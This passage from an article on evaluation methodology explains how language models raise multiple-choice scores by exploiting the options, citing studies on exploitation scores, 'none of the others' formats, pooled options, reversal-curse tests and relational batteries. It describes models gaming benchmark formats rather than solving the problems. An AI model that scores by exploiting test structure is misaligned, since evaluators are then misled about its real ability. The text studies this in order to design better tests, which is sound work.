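In the same choices-only test, the options in another law benchmark, LEXam, provided no clues to the answers. Its options, such as "i and iii", refer to statements in the question and have no legal content of their own. Nonsense items in a matching task have the same advantage.

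### How much models gain from seeing the options

Showing the options can also help a model that has the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared multiple-choice and free answers in 27 models, using questions from 15 benchmarks. Let M be a model's multiple-choice score, F its score when it has to produce the answer itself, and k the number of options. A model that guessed whenever it didn't know the answer would score F + (1 − F)/k on the multiple-choice version. Raman and colleagues define exploitation as the rest:

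E = M − F − (1 − F)/k.

A model that scores 60 per cent on free answers should reach 70 per cent with four options. If it reaches 90 per cent instead, E is 20 points.

The larger models scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, more than guessing can explain. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, generally gained the most. Small calculation errors, corrected by picking the nearest option, accounted for only about 23 per cent of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

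The gain can come from checking an answer against the options as well as from ruling them out one by one. If a model calculates 42 and the options are 36, 48, 54 and 60, its answer must be wrong, and it can try again. It may then solve the problem properly, which it would not have done without the list. E measures the total help that the options give, so it can't separate this checking from elimination.

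Harder wrong options don't reliably stop models from exploiting the options alone. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and most models were less able to exploit it this way. But they still beat chance, and two Mistral models exploited it more than MMLU.

An easier precaution is to make the model answer the question before it sees the options, then choose a letter without further reasoning. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-answer performance when models were tested this way. The method works only if the tester can stop the model from reasoning again once the options appear, which isn't possible with many reasoning models.

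### Changing the answer format

The other remedies differ in what they do to a learner who can eliminate. The table shows the chance of a correct result on one four-option question for learners who don't recognise the correct answer and guess afresh among the options they can't rule out:

| Format | Rules out nothing | Rules out two wrong options | Rules out all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 25% | 50% | 100% |
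| Right in all four orders of the options | 0.4% | 6% | 100% |
| "None of the others" replaces the correct option | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Free answer | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

*None of the Others* (2025) replaces the correct option with "None of the others" to separate reasoning from memorisation. A model that only remembers the correct answer's wording can't find it among the options. But the format doesn't detect elimination, because a learner who knows that the other three options are wrong will pick the new one, just as they would pick the blank on a reject probe.

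Raman and colleagues mixed the two cases. The phrase replaced the correct option on one question in k and a wrong option on the rest, so a model couldn't score well by always choosing it. With the question hidden, reasoning models' lead over other models fell from 12.6 to 5.3 points. The phrase was right only 25 per cent of the time, but the reasoning models chose it 56 per cent of the time, apparently because they treated the questions as possible tricks.

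A model may also fail because it tends to pick an option even when none fits. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct answers from some reading questions. Qwen3-32B picked a wrong option on 78 per cent of these questions when only the instructions allowed "none" as an answer, and on 52 per cent when "none of these" was a printed option. The designer should therefore first check that the model uses "none of these" correctly on questions that are easy for it, just as children learned to use the blank before the probes began.

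In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), the model answers without seeing any options, and a second model checks its answer against a reference. This method significantly changed the rankings of several models. A model that graded answers without the reference agreed poorly with human graders.

The method needs questions that make sense without options. Raman and colleagues had to drop every question with a phrase like "which of the following", and kept 7,130 of the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro. The method also needs correct reference answers. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found faults in the answers to 19 of 67 question templates. Removing those templates raised scores by 6 to 18 points when models had to compute the answer, but by only 2 to 6 points when they had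 options. With options, a model could often pick the answer marked correct even when it was faulty.

**Pooled options.** Eltahir and colleagues take several questions about the same text, put all their options into one list and ask the model to match each question to an answer. Five four-option questions give a list of 20 options, and the chance of guessing all five answers is 1 in 1,860,480, compared with 1 in 1,024 when the questions are asked separately. A model that knows four of the answers still has 16 options left for the fifth question, so it can't find the answer just by crossing out the ones it has used.

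All 18 models scored lower with pooled options. On the reading benchmark QuALITY, the strongest model lost 3 points and two of the weakest lost 24. Eltahir and colleagues call this loss the elimination credit, the part of the ordinary score that came from ruling out a question's own wrong options. To check that longer lists weren't the cause, they replaced the wrong options with correct answers to questions about other texts. On QuALITY, every model then scored at least as well as it had on the ordinary questions.

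However, the loss doesn't measure elimination exactly. A model that never eliminates anything, but compares options by plausibility and sometimes misjudges one, will also make more mistakes when there are more plausible options. The check used implausible options, so it can't rule out this explanation. Pooling also doesn't prevent all elimination. Between 82 and 97 per cent of the models' picks came from the question's own four options, so the models could mostly tell which options belonged to which question. A model that has narrowed the list to those four can eliminate as before.

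**Consistency.** *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups easy questions into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across variants and repeated tries. Much of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers right only 89 per cent of the time.

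A consistency rule, like a strict pass mark, protects against lucky guesses but not against a learner who can rule out every wrong option. It detects elimination better if the variants keep the question and correct answer but change the wrong options, because a learner who relies on knowing that particular options are wrong will then fail some variants.

### Facts that models can't reverse

Researchers have also tested whether language models derive relations they were never taught. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" did not learn "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse. *Putting reasons back into reasoning* gives their best-known example. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when given only her name.

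A question about a celebrity is a poor test of symmetry, even though this result looks like a failure of symmetry. The mother's name appears in far fewer texts than her son's, so the model may have too little information about it to retrieve anything. A newer model that answers the reversed question correctly may have been trained on texts that state the fact in both directions, so its success wouldn't show that it can reverse facts.

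In a fair test, the designer trains the model further on facts about invented people, each stated in only one direction, such as "Dalen Orvik's mother is Mira Tessen", and then asks who Mira Tessen's child is. Half of the facts should start with the parent and half with the child, so that neither kind of question is always the reversed one. The model also needs to correctly answer questions in the direction it was trained on, or a failure on the reversed ones means little.

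Free-response questions work best here, because a model given four possible children could rule out three if it has learned that they have other mothers, as the capuchin Raul ruled out items that already had partners. If the test must be multiple choice, every option should be a child whose mother the model has also learned in one direction only.

Reversing a fact stated in the prompt is a different task from reversing one learned in training. If the prompt says "Dalen Orvik's mother is Mira Tessen" and then asks for Mira's child, both names are in the prompt. A model can therefore answer correctly even if it can't reverse anything it learned in training, so the designer should report the two results separately.

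### Two-step questions and direct links

The question "In which country is the city that has the Uffizi Gallery?" is meant to require two links, from the gallery to Florence and from Florence to Italy, with Florence as the node. But many texts mention the Uffizi and Italy together, so a model can learn this direct link and answer "Italy" without using Florence. In the laboratory, this would be like showing A1 with C1 during training and then counting the AC trial as a test of transitivity.

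The designer can search the training text for passages that mention both the first and last items, and drop any question whose two items appear together. Outsiders can't see the training text of most commercial models. Even with full access, a search for exact names could miss translations and paraphrases.

Invented first items avoid the problem. Suppose the designer trains the model on the sentence "The Velmar Museum is in Tartu" and then asks which country the museum is in. The model already knows that Tartu is in Estonia, but no text has ever linked the museum to Estonia. Several precautions still apply:

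1. **Check both steps.** Ask which city the museum is in and which country Tartu is in. A model that doesn't know one of these facts can't be expected to combine them.
2. **Move the museum.** Train a second copy of the model with the same museum in Porto. A model that answers from the sound of the name will give the same country both times and can be right for only one of the two copies.
3. **Remove the first fact.** Ask the question of a copy that never learned where the museum is. This shows how often the model would name the right country by guessing a common answer.
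4. **Fix how much the model may write.** If it writes "Tartu" on the way to "Estonia", it has more room to combine the facts than if it must answer in one word. A failure in the one-word version doesn't show that the model can't make the connection in writing.

Moving the museum is the most informative of these checks because it changes one link and leaves the other unchanged, as retraining only the AB pairs does in a simulated network.

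### A battery of derived relations

Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2025) ran a much broader test of language models in *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*. They wrote 1,364 problems and made ten versions of each with different nonsense words. In a typical problem, the model is told that COR is the same as WUG and WUG is different from LOM, and is asked whether COR is the same as LOM. It may answer only yes or no.

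Most problems had between one and five relevant statements, and some had an irrelevant one as well. The correct answer was yes on half of them, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent. The results, in per cent, were:

| Relation | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT OSS 20B | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same, different | 71 | 83 | 99 | 100 |
| Same, opposite | 55 | 61 | 91 | 94 |
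| More, less | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Before, after | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Contains, is part of | 93 | 99 | 87 | 99 |
| I–you, here–there, now–then | 87 | 92 | 88 | 90 |
| Analogy | 47 | 55 | 83 | 84 |
| Transformation of function | 69 | 82 | 97 | 99 |

The test in the last row checked whether a word's meaning changed correctly through a chain of relations. For example, if AGU means "yes", BUR means the same as AGU, and LOP means the opposite of BUR, then LOP does not mean "yes".

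The two GPT models are reasoning models, and Eltahir and colleagues note that their reasoning can't be switched off. The GPT models could therefore reason step by step before giving their one-word answer, while the Llama models, which aren't reasoning models, had to answer at once. This may explain much of the gap between them.

The averages also aren't a fair comparison of the relations. In the same–opposite problems, each statement can use either relation, so the number of combinations doubles with every added statement. If the battery includes each combination equally often, about half of these problems have five statements. A chain of "more" and "less" gives a definite answer only if every statement points the same way, so only about a fifth of those problems have five statements. The Llama models' scores on same–opposite problems fell from near-perfect with one statement to chance on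 the longest chains, so comparing relations at the same length would be fairer.

Elimination can't explain the high scores as it can on a matching test, because the model had no list of items to choose from. But yes-or-no questions allow a related shortcut. The same–opposite problems ask only about these two relations, so a model could treat "opposite" as "switch to the other one" and get every answer right. The matching tests for opposition that offered only two plausible options had the same weakness.

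Familiar wording is harder to rule out. The nonsense words make it unlikely that the models had seen these exact problems, but Raemaekers and colleagues acknowledge that similar ones are almost certainly in the training data. A model could also follow simple rules about the wording:

- In same–different problems, answer as if the items are different whenever the word "different" appears.
- In same–opposite problems, count how often "opposite" appears, and treat the items as the same if the number is even.

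Both rules work on chains without irrelevant statements but fail when an irrelevant statement contains the word in question. On the same–opposite problems, irrelevant statements largely didn't affect the GPT models, which suggests that they weren't simply counting. The Llama models became significantly less accurate when irrelevant statements were added.

Raemaekers and colleagues also repeated all the tests with the statements in random order. Most scores changed little, although GPT OSS 120B lost about 5 points on several relations and Llama 3.1 405B lost 9 on transformation of function. This is evidence against the models using rules that depend on the order of the statements, but not against their counting words. A designer could measure how well such rules score by running each as a benchmark agent on the published problems.

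On analogy problems with "more" and "less", the Llama models scored under 25 per cent, well below chance, so they were probably following a rule that the scoring counted as wrong. For example, a model might be told that A is more than B and B is more than C, then asked whether the two relations are the same. The expected answer is yes, but Raemaekers and colleagues point out that the two differences might not be equal in size, which makes "no" defensible.

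In an earlier study with a shorter version of the test, adults scored between 80 and 90 per cent on most relations and about 65 per cent on analogy. Nobody has given people this battery, so the results don't show whether the models are better than people at the same problems.

### Which laboratory checks carry over

| Laboratory check | Use with a language model |
|---|---|
| Listing every right and wrong pair from training | Possible for the prompt and any added training, but not for the original training text |
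| New items assigned to classes at random | Works with nonsense words, though the form of the problem may still be familiar |
| Blank comparison | Works as "none of the others", after a check that the model uses it properly |
| Scoring the first probe separately | Unnecessary if each probe starts a new conversation without memory of earlier ones |
| Recording what the learner looked at | Written reasoning is the nearest substitute, but it may leave out what decided the answer |
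| Training many networks from different starting weights | Too expensive for a large model, though the designer can repeat any added training |

A model with fixed weights carries nothing from one separate conversation to the next, so each probe can start afresh. This is an advantage over testing animals and people.

The battery by Raemaekers and colleagues states the relations in words such as "same", whose logic the models have met many times. Sidman's task never tells the learner that the items are equivalent. A designer can give a language model this version in a prompt:

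1. Make up nine nonsense words and assign them at random to A1 to C3.
2. List AB and BC trials in random order, each with its sample, three options and the correct choice. Take the wrong options from the same set as the correct one.
3. Ask a single AC question in each new conversation, and vary the position of the correct option.
4. Repeat the test without the BC trials. The average score over many sets should fall to 33 per cent.
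5. Restore the BC trials, but swap C1 and C2 throughout. The answers for A1 and A2 should swap too, while the answer for A3 stays the same.
6. Repeat everything with new words. A model that makes up a consistent pairing for each set will match the planned classes in four sets only 1 time in 1,296.

The choice of wrong options matters even more with large language models than with people. People forget many of the wrong pairs, but a model can look up all of them in its prompt.

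A model that passes all six steps has used the BC trials to connect A items to C items. It may have learned to do this from the many chains of reasoning in its training text, much as AutoHebb learned to infer groups over thousands of practice episodes. The test can't show whether a model without that experience would do the same.
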